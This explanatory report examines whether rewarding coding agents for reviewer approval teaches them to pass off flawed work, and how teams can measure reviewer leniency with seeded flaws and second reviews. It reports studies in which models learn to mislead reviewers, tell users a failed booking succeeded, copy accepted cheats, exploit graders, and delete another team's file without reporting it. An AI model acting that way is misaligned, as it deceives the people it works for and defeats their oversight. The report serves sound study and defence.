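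Across a wider set of Python projects, reviewers' comments on agents' work were more neutral or positive than their comments on people's work. Huang and colleagues think plausible-looking code makes reviewers less vigilant. The evidence for this is thin, partly because they measured duplication in only one project and did not separate merged pull requests from rejected ones. They also excluded bots' comments, but *Merged, Not Measured* reports that in crewAI, a maintainer's own account posted AI-written reviews on most of the agents' pull requests. Some of the neutral or positive comments may therefore have been written by AI systems.

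Reviewers seldom mention existing code elsewhere in the project, whether an agent or a person wrote the change. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, searched 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests for the names of such code and found them in 6.5%. Farrag found no robust difference between agents' pull requests and people's, though the automated search misses many references. If duplication is as common in agents' work as it was in crewAI, ordinary review probably lets much of it through.

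Merge rates carry some information about what happens later. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed merged pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 for 90 days. The merge rates below come from Kraishan's counts, which include pull requests still open.

| Author | Share merged | Reverts within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 83% | 6.1% |
| People | 76% | 11.5% |
| Cursor | 65% | 11.4% |
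| Claude Code | 59% | 10.5% |
| Devin | 54% | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43% | 12.5% |

Codex had the highest merge rate and the fewest reverts, while the two agents with the lowest merge rates had the most reverts. This is roughly what we would expect if projects merge good work more often. But only Codex and Devin differed clearly from people, and users choose different agents for different tasks. Kraishan also counted any later commit to the pull request's most-changed file as a revert if its message looked like one, so some of the reverts may have undone other changes.

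Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) point out in *Will It Survive?* that developers can review Codex's work before they open a pull request. Weak attempts may therefore never appear in the data, which would help explain both of Codex's figures.

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab tracked the lines that 1,470 agent and 1,332 human pull requests had added to 215 projects, until somebody changed them or 2025 ended. When each pull request counts equally, agents' lines were changed at a 17% lower rate than human lines in the same project. When each line counts equally, there was no clear difference. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the changes to agents' code and 32.5% of the changes to human code. These results, like the flat revert rate at the company that doubled its output, give no sign that merged agent code is unusually bad.

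Other researchers have reached different conclusions, partly because they measured differently. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, ran 88 versions of their analysis. Code from Copilot and other agents that work under a developer's supervision almost never appeared to need changes sooner than human code. For Devin, the result depended on the method. An earlier study by Xia and Miller had found more bug-fixing in agents' code, but on the new data that finding depended on how the researchers identified bug fixes.

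All of these survival studies compare merged agent code with merged human code. They suggest that a merge is about as strong evidence of correctness for agent code as for human code, but they don't show how often merged code of either kind is correct.

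## Does training on human approval teach models to pass off flawed work?

No developer is known to have used merge acceptance to train the agents in the survival studies, and rewarding approval could change what approved code is like.

Training on human approval can fail in two ways. Suppose an agent gets 60% of its changes right both before and after training. If reviewers still catch the same share of its flaws, the agent has failed to learn to write better code. If they miss more of them, it has learned to produce flaws that get past reviewers. Researchers often describe this second outcome as misleading people, though it requires no intention to deceive.

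A researcher can tell the two apart only by knowing which work is correct, so most of the experiments use programming puzzles or school mathematics, where the answers are known.

### Rewarding code that survives a quick check

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the first experiment of this kind on code, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They gave a small code-writing model, DeepSeek-Coder-7B, programming puzzles from the APPS collection, which have an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its puzzle.

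Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of such programs to train a reward model, so they ran a pilot study of how people check code. People typically wrote two or three simple tests per program. To imitate this, the training reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. The reward agreed with people's verdicts (correlation 0.59) almost as well as people agreed with each other (0.63).

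Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering then judged programs from the original model and the trained one, without knowing which model had written each program. They had ten minutes for each program, could write and run their own tests, and earned more for correct verdicts.

The students approved 14.3 percentage points more of the trained model's programs, although they were hardly more likely to be correct. The students' verdicts were wrong 45.7% of the time, up from 31.3%. On problems that both models got wrong, the false-accept rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

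Approvals and errors rose by almost the same amount. The error rate rises when reviewers approve more flawed programs and falls when they approve more correct ones. If correctness did not change at all, nearly all the added approvals went to flawed programs.

The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. In terms of signal detection theory, their discernment fell because the code had changed, not because they had become careless. The experiment therefore covers the first two links of the feedback loop, from the reward to the agent and from the agent's output to what reviewers see. The reward stayed fixed, so nothing fed back into it.

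A flawed program from the original model typically failed the first test a student wrote. Flawed programs from the trained model could pass all three to five of a student's tests, even though those tests were not part of its training. These programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so students relied on running the code instead of following its logic. They contained less of the code that students liked to check first, such as a list lookup that might run past the end of the list.

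In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the original model's program passed 58.3% but had a clear layout that made its error easy to find. In other cases, the trained model's program was less faulty than the original's, so some of the extra false accepts may have come from code that was closer to correct.

Wen and colleagues also trained a version of the model on all the tests. That version did become correct more often, and approval and false accepts rose much less than with the two-test reward. This is the experiment's best evidence that the shallow check caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

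The evidence is still thin. Nine of the ten students made more errors on the trained model's programs, but with so few people the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The students judged short puzzle solutions from a model that is now very old, and none of them had to maintain the code afterwards.

### A dispute over the training setup

In the same paper's second experiment, a model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. People's false-accept rate also rose, by about 24 points. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and concluded that this result was probably an artefact.

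The training software had cut the stories so short that the model lacked the information to answer an estimated 88% of the questions. The reward model received none of the story. Without that information, a model cannot learn to answer correctly, so it can earn more reward only by making its answers sound correct.

Chandna and colleagues fixed one of the two versions of this experiment. They supplied the whole story, switched to a newer model that could fit all of it, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose with the reward, to more than 70%. They then truncated the story again but kept the other changes. The model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original effect was evidently fragile, though they did not repeat the part with human judges.

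The programming experiment had milder versions of these problems. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut off before the end, and the model's programs were limited to 384 tokens. A tight limit favours dense code, which might explain some of the convoluted programs. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this experiment, but write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if the flaws explained most of its effect. They accept that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead, but question how much the experiment shows about ordinary training.

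Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward were intended to simulate poor supervision, and that they had never instructed the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so. They added that popular training software often cuts off long inputs, that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this, and that a person with three minutes cannot read a long article either.

The reply answers the charge that the researchers engineered the deception, but it is weak for the story experiment, where honest work had almost no chance of being rewarded. Honest work was usually rewarded in the programming experiment, because a correct program always passed the two simple tests. That experiment also included a model trained on all of the tests. It probably had the same length limits, and if so, those limits cannot explain why the model trained on two tests misled people so much more.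 The programming result is therefore more credible, but nobody has published a repaired version of that experiment.

It also fits the earlier experiments with faulty checkers, in which random errors mostly slowed learning and systematic errors did more damage. Two simple tests make systematic errors because they pass any program that fails only on difficult inputs.

### AI judges as weak reviewers

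A language model can stand in for a careless reviewer and costs less than a student. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained models on the verdicts of an AI judge that saw their answers to school mathematics problems but not the solutions. During training, the judge's pass rate rose from about 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. If the judge accepted every correct answer, the share of wrong answers it accepted must have risen from 65% to about 93%.

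A control model, rewarded for matching the known answer, showed no such inflation. The researchers had deliberately held accuracy down by suppressing the model's reasoning, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a model free to improve would have improved. They also point out that the gap between pass rate and accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers. The model of merge rates had a similar limit for agents that are nearly always right.

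*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) used two small models that initially solved 33% and 61% of similar problems. As training went on, AI judges accepted more answers while accuracy on new problems stayed flat or fell. A scoring program can mark a good answer wrong because of formatting, so the researchers rechecked 300 accepted answers that had been scored as wrong and found only 17 such mistakes.

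A stronger judge does not necessarily solve the problem. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared judges that reason before scoring with judges that don't. Models trained on the reasoning judges got high marks even from a separate "gold-standard" judge by writing adversarial outputs, which exploit a judge's weaknesses. The same tricks worked on Arena-Hard, a common benchmark, even when the judge was a strong model, GPT-4.1. A company that checked its reviewer by hiring a second, similar reviewer could be misled in the same way.

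These experiments involve neither people nor code. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) come closer to a coding agent's normal work by training agents on software projects whose automated graders had loopholes. Over the course of training, the agents exploited the graders in 36.9% of cases without repairs, and in 0.06% when the researchers patched each loophole soon after an agent found it.

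The agents also learned more with the repairs. On new problems, at least one of eight attempts succeeded 46.7% of the time, compared with 21.7% without repairs. The two failures can therefore occur together, because training does little to teach an agent the task while it is collecting reward from a loophole.

Lu and colleagues let the agents keep the reward for an exploit and fixed only the grader. They reasoned that punishing exploits would give agents a reason to hide them, and in their comparison, penalties did worse than fixing the grader. Fixing the grader is harder when it is a human reviewer, because somebody first has to notice what the reviewer missed.

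### Approval from the people who use the model

A model has no information about paid evaluators like the students in Wen and colleagues' study, but it does have some about its users and can adapt to it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using other language models to simulate the users. They repeatedly collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, trained a chatbot on them, and had the new version talk to more simulated users.

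In one scenario, the chatbot tried to book a trip and the booking tool returned an error. Users disliked hearing about errors and could not see what the tool had returned, so within a few rounds the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. Users gave their approval without knowing that the booking had failed, and their feedback would have been different if they had given it after arriving at the airport.

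In another scenario, users asked a chatbot therapist about harmful habits, and some rewarded it for encouraging those habits. Even when only 2% of users did so, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage their habits, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. This behaviour would barely show in an evaluation that averages over users. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

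Coding agents are in a similar position, since they know which project they are working on and can often see who reviews it. In principle, an agent could learn to do careful work for strict projects and work that only looks polished for lenient ones. Comparing each outcome with the project's own average would not prevent this, because the polished attempts would still score above the average in a lenient project. Nobody has reported a coding agent doing this.

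Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the behaviour by having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking scenario, this stopped the chatbot from lying, but it learned instead to talk users out of the trip, for instance by raising doubts about the weather. Mixing in safety examples barely reduced the harm, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data, though it did improve the model's scores on safety tests.

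The researchers used simulated users and designed some of them to be vulnerable, which is an obvious objection to the result. Williams and colleagues respond that the result only requires a small minority of real users to be vulnerable. That assumption is reasonable for the therapy scenario. The booking scenario doesn't need it, because nobody can give accurate feedback on something they cannot see.

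#### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case with real users is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, after which ChatGPT endorsed a user's belief that they were a prophet. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

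The usual safeguards did not stop the release. Offline tests looked good, and in an A/B test the users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after completing the rollout.

This is evidence for the first step in the loop, where training on approval changes the model's behaviour, but the cause is uncertain. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It hasn't published a comparison with a version trained without the ratings. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

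In OpenAI's case, an A/B test favoured the worse version, and the same could happen in the tests that Cursor and GitHub run. OpenAI reversed its decision quickly because flattery is easy to recognise once people start sharing examples. A slightly higher rate of hidden bugs would be harder to notice because people would have no examples to share.

#### When approval makes a bad habit grow

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on approval increases a given behaviour. For a small amount of training, their result for a behaviour that is either present or absent comes down to

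change in s ≈ β · s(1 − s) · (r₁ − r₀)

where s is the share of the model's responses that show the behaviour, β is the strength of training, and r₁ and r₀ are the average rewards with and without it. A model becomes more sycophantic if agreeing with a user's false belief earns more, on average, than correcting it. In their experiments such gaps were common, and they predicted which way the model moved.

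The same formula applies to the two policies from the worked model. Polished work earns 0.05 less than careful work under strict review, so training makes it rarer, but it earns 0.12 more under lenient review, so training makes it more common. The factor s(1 − s) is close to zero for a behaviour the model almost never tries, so such a habit starts slowly. This slow start offers limited protection. Williams and colleagues began with a safety-trained model that behaved almost perfectly in most of their scenarios, and it still learned the harmful behaviour in a handful of rounds.

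#### Agents that keep editing

Current coding agents show some eagerness to please. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026) tested Codex and Claude Code on small, clean programs. A simulated developer asked for more refactoring ten times in a row, without saying what to change. Nearly all the improvement in code quality came in the first round, but the agents left the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 turns. Some rewrote many times the length of the original program before they first stopped, and every model sometimes resumed editing after declaring the work done.

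Jiang and colleagues describe this as sycophancy in code, but the agents may have been following instructions, since the developer kept asking for edits. The experiment also cannot show where the habit came from, because the companies don't disclose how they trained these models. An approval reward would be slow to remove this type of flaw, because the person who asked for the edit gets one, and the unnecessary code becomes a problem only for whoever maintains it.

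### Cheating spreads without retraining

An accepted flaw can also influence agents directly, because merged code stays in the project, where the next agent will read it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, on how agents respond to work that was accepted despite breaking the rules. The agents' weights stayed fixed throughout.

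Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the test. Most experiments used gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, and 7% of its agents cheated when they worked alone.

Vaid then let agents read a record of their teammates' submissions. When the record contained a cheat labeled "accepted", 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In their reasoning, agents often cited the acceptance as a reason to copy the cheat.

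Both the acceptance label and the sight of the cheat made agents more likely to copy it. When a note added that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw these cheats in the record still cheated. Strict review therefore reduces the spread, but agents can still learn a cheat by seeing it. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better before the cheat had been accepted than after. With the warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label and 82% if it was marked as accepted.

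The effect carried over to a second problem in the same conversation, where the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had started with an empty record. It nearly vanished when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Only the text in the model's context had changed, so deleting that text should undo most of the damage. Vaid leaves open whether training on accepted cheats would have a lasting effect.

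These rates are probably much higher than they would be in a normal project. Honest code could never pass the faulty test, so copying the cheat was the only way to get work accepted. In most projects, a correct change has a good chance of being merged. Most acceptances also came from an automated check, whereas in a real project they would come from a lenient reviewer. Not every model was susceptible. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

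### How often current models cheat

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) describes one scenario in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

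The table shows some of the results. The figures for Claude and Grok come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
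| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The best of these models rarely cheat, so the small models in the training experiments may not predict what a leading coding agent will do. Rates for Google DeepMind's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so modern training does not inevitably produce frequent cheating. However, low rates depend on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments with an accepted cheat in view, but did so in about one in 25 of Gray Swan's runs. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations.

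Gray Swan's test also covers less than all flawed work that wins approval. It counts the shortcuts its scenarios are built to reveal, such as tampering with a scorer or crossing a boundary. An agent that fixed the web shop's export by skipping customers might have made an honest mistake, and could score 0% on such a test.

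## How can a team tell lenient reviewers from better agents?

Neither a low cheating rate nor the merge rate is enough to show that reviewers catch an agent's honest mistakes. In the worked model, a merge rate of 78% could come from either lenient reviewers or a better agent. The merge rate depends on three unknowns (p, a and f), so a team has to measure two of them separately to work out the third.

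### Correcting the merge rate

Solving m = pa + (1 − p)f for p gives

p = (m − f)/(a − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common something is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) is one of several recent papers that apply it to AI judges. In code review, the reviewer is the imperfect test. The table applies the correction to a merge rate of 78.2%.

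| Rates used | a | f | Implied share of correct changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old values | 0.90 | 0.20 | 83.1% |
| Only f remeasured | 0.90 | 0.50 | 70.5% |
| Both remeasured | 0.97 | 0.50 | 60.0% |

A team that keeps using its old rates for how often reviewers accept correct and incorrect changes concludes that the agent has improved from 60% correct to 83%. If it remeasures both rates, it finds that the agent is still at 60% and the apparent improvement came from leniency. Remeasuring only f, the rate for incorrect changes, is not enough, because reviewers now also accept a larger share of correct changes, and the team would mistake that for better work by the agent.

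The merge rate is a weighted average of a and f, the rates at which reviewers merge correct and incorrect changes, so it cannot exceed a. If the observed merge rate is higher than the old value of a, the old rates are out of date. Lenient reviewers merge 90.4% of the polished agent's changes, which under the old rates would mean that 100.6% of them were correct. But by the time the merge rate is this high, the agent has finished learning to polish.

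Dividing by a − f also magnifies errors. A one-point error in the merge rate shifts the estimate of p by 1.4 points when the gap is 0.70 and by 2.1 points when it is 0.47. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the gap is small, and that reusing old error rates assumes the judge has not changed. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), the researchers measured an AI judge's error rates on 164 labelled pairs of review comments and applied them to 65,704 pairs, including a type that did not appear in the 164. They call this assumption "plausible but untested". A team that measures f in January and uses it in June makes a similar assumption about its reviewers.

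### Seeded flaws and known good changes

A team can measure f directly by putting seeded flaws in the review queue and counting how many the reviewers approve. For the web shop, a developer could take a correct fix for the sales export, add the lines that silently skip customers, and submit it as the agent's work.

To measure how often reviewers accept correct patches, a team needs control patches that are known to be correct. METR used human changes that projects had already merged. A merge alone is weak proof that a change is correct, so the best controls have also run for months without trouble and passed a second careful examination.

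With both rates, the team can also tell whether its reviewers have lowered their standards or become worse at spotting flaws. In the signal detection model, d′ = z(a) − z(f) and c = −(z(a) + z(f))/2, where z is the inverse of Φ. As the reviewers in the table become lenient, d′ falls only slightly while c drops from −0.2 to −0.9, so they have mostly lowered their standards.

The number of seeds needed depends on how small a change the team wants to detect. To compare two periods, it needs roughly

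n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [f₁(1 − f₁) + f₂(1 − f₂)]/(f₂ − f₁)²

seeded flaws in each. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. Detecting a rise in f from 20% to 30% takes about 290 seeded flaws per period. A rise of that size matters, because in the worked model polished work starts to earn more than careful work when f reaches 0.29. Detecting a jump from 20% to 50% takes only about 36.

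If seeds make up 5% of the queue, 290 of them require 5,800 pull requests. The company that set out to double its output averaged about 7,000 pull requests a month, so it could run this test monthly. A team with 200 a month would need more than two years for each period. The smaller team could detect the jump to 50% within four months, but its agent may have been updated hundreds of times by then.

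### Airports, exam boards and a crime laboratory

Airports have long tested their security staff with fake threats. In threat image projection, the scanner adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, bomb or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. Screeners then see threats more often, which should counter the low-prevalence effect, and get feedback they would otherwise rarely receive. Under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

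In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) studied an airport where screeners caught 88% of the fake threats projected into X-ray images of bags. When 51 screeners rated a sample of the images, about a third looked unrealistic. Some items seemed to pass through other objects, and some lay where no terrorist would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The hit rate therefore probably overstates how many real threats screeners would catch. It is still useful for comparing screeners, since those who do well on projected threats also do better on a certification test.

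A code review team can therefore learn from a trend in f even if the seeds are somewhat too easy, as long as they stay equally easy. The correction formula needs the actual level of f, so seeds that are too easy would make the correction inaccurate. Riz à Porta and colleagues also found that only 8% of the threats projected into packed bags looked unrealistic, compared with 65% of those projected onto loose items in a tray. A flaw may likewise be easier to disguise in a long, complicated change.

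Such a programme is of little use unless someone analyses the results. The US Government Accountability Office audited the American version in 2016 and reported in *Aviation Security* that airports had submitted incomplete data every year from 2009 to 2014, and that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had not analysed the data nationally. After analysing the data, the TSA concluded in 2017 that the images helped keep screeners vigilant but were a poor guide to what training they needed.

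Exam boards in England add answers that senior examiners have already marked to each examiner's workload, typically at a rate of about 5%, without telling the examiner which ones they are. An examiner whose marks are too far off may get guidance or retraining, or have to stop marking. In *Marking consistency metrics*, Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira analysed 16.4 million marking records, nearly all from these pre-marked answers. On questions worth six marks, consistency was roughly stable from 2013 to 2017. This shows that people can make the same kind of judgement for years without becoming less consistent, although the exam boards had no unmonitored examiners for comparison.

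Rhead and colleagues also list ways the results could look too good. Exam boards could choose answers that are easy to mark, and examiners could remember a seed. The agreed mark can also be wrong, and they suspect this when most examiners give a different one. Similarly, if nearly every reviewer objects to a "known good" patch, the team should check the patch before blaming the reviewers.

The Houston Forensic Science Center tests its analysts with fake cases disguised as real ones. Its quality staff submit them through the police property room, under the names of real officers who have agreed to it. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that analysts completed 901 such cases between 2015 and 2018 and recognised 51 of them as tests. They recognised some toxicology cases because the handwriting on the forms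 was too neat for a police officer. Other clues were consecutive case numbers and a piece of fired evidence that looked "too clean".

The analysts know that the programme exists. They get a gift card for spotting a test and pay $1 for a wrong guess, and their explanations help the quality staff make later tests more realistic. A software team could copy this cheaply and would also learn which seeds to leave out of its estimate of f. Staffing costs more, since Hundl and colleagues think a programme like theirs, which aims to test 5% of casework, needs at least two full-time people.

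The disguise is worth some effort because people work differently when they know which case is a test. *Blind testing in firearms* notes that declared tests may inflate accuracy. Hundl and colleagues describe a 1977 study in which laboratories received both declared and disguised samples and made more errors, in both directions, on the disguised ones.

### Reviewing old pull requests again

A team can also give current reviewers a fixed set of old pull requests with the original verdicts hidden. The code is the same, so any change in the approval rate must come from the reviewing. The NAEP, a national assessment of American school students, rescores students' answers from earlier years in this way and calls it trend scoring.

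The choice of old cases can make reviewers seem to have changed when they haven't. Suppose the strict reviewers in the worked model never change. If they saw their old pull requests again, they would approve 81% of those they had merged and 31% of those they had rejected, because every reviewer is somewhat inconsistent. In a set with equal numbers of merged and rejected pull requests, the approval rate would rise from 50% to 56%, and the team would conclude that its reviewers had become more lenient. In a set of only merged pull requests, the rate would fall from 100% to 81%, and the reviewers would seem to have become much stricter.

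*Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) gives examples in which this problem alone makes a standard test indicate leniency, strictness or no drift. In the paper's solution, a second person scores some of the answers at the time of the original scoring. Later, for all answers that got the same first score, the analyst compares the new scores with those earlier second scores. In simulations, this method detected real drift well, unlike the standard test.

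Old pull requests are also hard to hide in a live queue because they belong to an earlier version of the code, and reviewers who know they are being tested will probably read more carefully than usual. A frozen set of old pull requests can therefore show whether reviewers' standards have changed, but it will tend to miss leniency caused by haste or fatigue.

### Independent second reviews

Two people can review the same live pull request without seeing each other's verdict. This takes extra time but requires no fake code, and it shows how much the merge rate depends on who reviews.

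Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews. Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings between March and August 2026. After adjusting for differences between reviewers, Zhang and Esposito found that the agent had improved by about half a standard deviation. The unadjusted average hardly moved because a second reviewer, who joined in May, gave scores 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first reviewer's on the same batches of interviews. Conversely, in code review, the merge rate could rise without any change in the agent or the reviewers if a lenient reviewer took over more of the queue.

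The newcomer marked the agent down much more for slow responses but flagged fewer critical failures. A reviewer may likewise be strict about variable names and still let security holes through, so a team with enough seeds should estimate f separately for each kind of flaw.

Overlapping reviews cannot detect leniency that everyone shares. Zhang and Esposito acknowledge that if both reviewers' standards drift together, the result is "indistinguishable from movement in the agent". Habituation and a growing queue are likely to affect a whole team, so the leniency that matters most here is probably shared. Seeded flaws can detect it because the right verdict is known in advance.

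Simple agreement between reviewers is also a poor measure. If reviewers in the worked model make independent errors, two strict ones agree on 76% of pull requests and two lenient ones agree on 77%. Cohen's kappa is a better measure because it corrects for the agreement expected by chance. It is 0.50 for the strict reviewers and 0.31 for the lenient ones. For short NAEP questions, the acceptable level is above 0.7, according to NCES's *Reliability Statistics for Items Rescored for Current-Year Rater Consistency*. Even the strict reviewers fall short of that, so a team should compare its kappa with its own past values.

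An AI system can provide the second review more cheaply. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on real bugs traced to the pull requests that introduced them. With up to five comments per pull request, the best reviewer found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before the merge, but only 64.2% of those that had got past human review and were found later. An AI review will therefore probably underestimate how many flaws people miss.

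Research on examiners suggests that drift doesn't always go towards leniency. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* describes scorers who became slightly stricter on some parts of essays and moderately more lenient on others. The combined effect was less than one point on scales of more than 400 points. Individual examiners can still change a good deal. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed a large group of examiners from 2002 to 2014 and found that an examiner's strictness in one year was a poor predictor of their strictness in the next. Exam scorers work from detailed guidelines, which most code reviewers don't have, so code reviewers' standards may drift more.

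### Warning signs in the review log

Most teams will look at their existing records before they plant any bugs. These records cover how closely people review the code, which is the loop's third link, but not whether the code was correct.

A long approval streak is the least useful sign. If verdicts are independent, the chance of ten approvals in a row is m¹⁰, where m is the merge rate, or about 9% at a merge rate of 78.2%. This chance depends only on the merge rate, so a streak gives no further evidence of whether reviewers are lenient or the agent has improved. A reviewer whose approvals are more clustered than chance would predict is worth checking, since they may be approving queued changes in bulk without reading them, but they may also have received a batch of easy changes.

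Review time is more informative at the extremes. If someone approves a 600-line change 40 seconds after opening it, they almost certainly did not read it then, though they might have watched the agent write it. The time between the request and the approval is much less useful because it includes time in the queue. Normal review times don't guarantee quality. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, students spent slightly longer on the programs that fooled them more often.

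Fewer comments could mean less scrutiny or better code, as the studies of GitHub reviewers showed. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research at Microsoft in which only 15% of review comments pointed to possible defects, so a drop in comments might mean only that the agent has learned the project's naming rules. The same paper cites a study of Mozilla in which 54% of reviews missed bugs in the changes they approved, so flawed approvals were common before coding agents existed.

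A silent approval leaves no evidence of checking in the log, but the reviewer may have read every line and found nothing to say. At the company that doubled its output, silent approvals became more common while reverts stayed flat.

These signs are most useful for deciding where to test. A team with few seeds could place more of them with reviewers who approve large changes quickly and without comment. It would then have to weight the results by each group's share of the queue, or its overall estimate of f would be too high.

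### Seeds that match the agent's current mistakes

Seeded flaws measure how often reviewers miss similar flaws, but an agent's flaws change with training. Suppose the team in the worked model keeps using seeds based on the careful agent's mistakes after the agent has become polished. Lenient reviewers approve half of the changes with seeded flaws but 85% of the agent's own flawed changes. With a merge rate of 90.4% and f = 0.50, the formula puts the share of correct changes at 86%, when the true share is 45%.

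Using up-to-date seeds removes this error but leaves a lot of uncertainty. With f at 0.85, the gap between a and f is only 0.12. Even with 290 seeds, the margin of error on f is about 4 points either way, so the share of correct changes could be anywhere from 16% to 59%. If reviewers can hardly tell good work from bad, no correction can recover much from their verdicts. Measuring f is still useful, because an f of 0.85 is reason enough to stop training on those merges.

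The best source of new seeds is the agent's own recent mistakes. Developers can trace bugs back to the pull requests that introduced them, as *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* does, and adapt those bugs to the current code. But this yields only bugs that somebody noticed. The unnoticed ones are probably harder to see, so f will tend to be too low and the agent will look better than it is.

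Reviewers may also learn to recognise changes with planted bugs, for example because these changes don't match any task on the team's list. Reviewers who expect planted bugs will probably read more carefully. That is good for the product, but it means the team can compare only periods with similar numbers of planted bugs.

At 15 minutes per review, 290 seeded flaws take reviewers about 73 hours in each period. The team also has to keep the flaws out of the product, most safely by recording the reviewer's verdict and closing the pull request before anything merges. If the flawed code has to be merged, the team needs to keep a list of the seeded flaws and should block releases until all of them are removed. The seeded flaws must also stay out of the training data. They are submitted under the agent's name, so a system that automatically collects merges would otherwise reward the agent for bugs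 the team wrote.

### Testing people who have not agreed to it

Companies can tell their reviewers that some pull requests will contain planted flaws without saying which ones. Analysts at the Houston laboratory knew about its testing programme and still failed to recognise most of the tests. If missing a planted flaw counts against someone's pay, reviewers have a reason to hunt for planted flaws and warn each other. With only a few planted flaws per reviewer, the results would also be too noisy to judge individuals fairly.

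Open-source maintainers have made no such agreement. Researchers at the University of Minnesota caused an uproar with a project that involved deliberately flawed patches for the Linux kernel. The university's computer science department apologised for the "inappropriately designed" work in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021). Volunteers had to clean up afterwards, and the kernel's advisory board re-reviewed 435 contributions associated with the university, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*.

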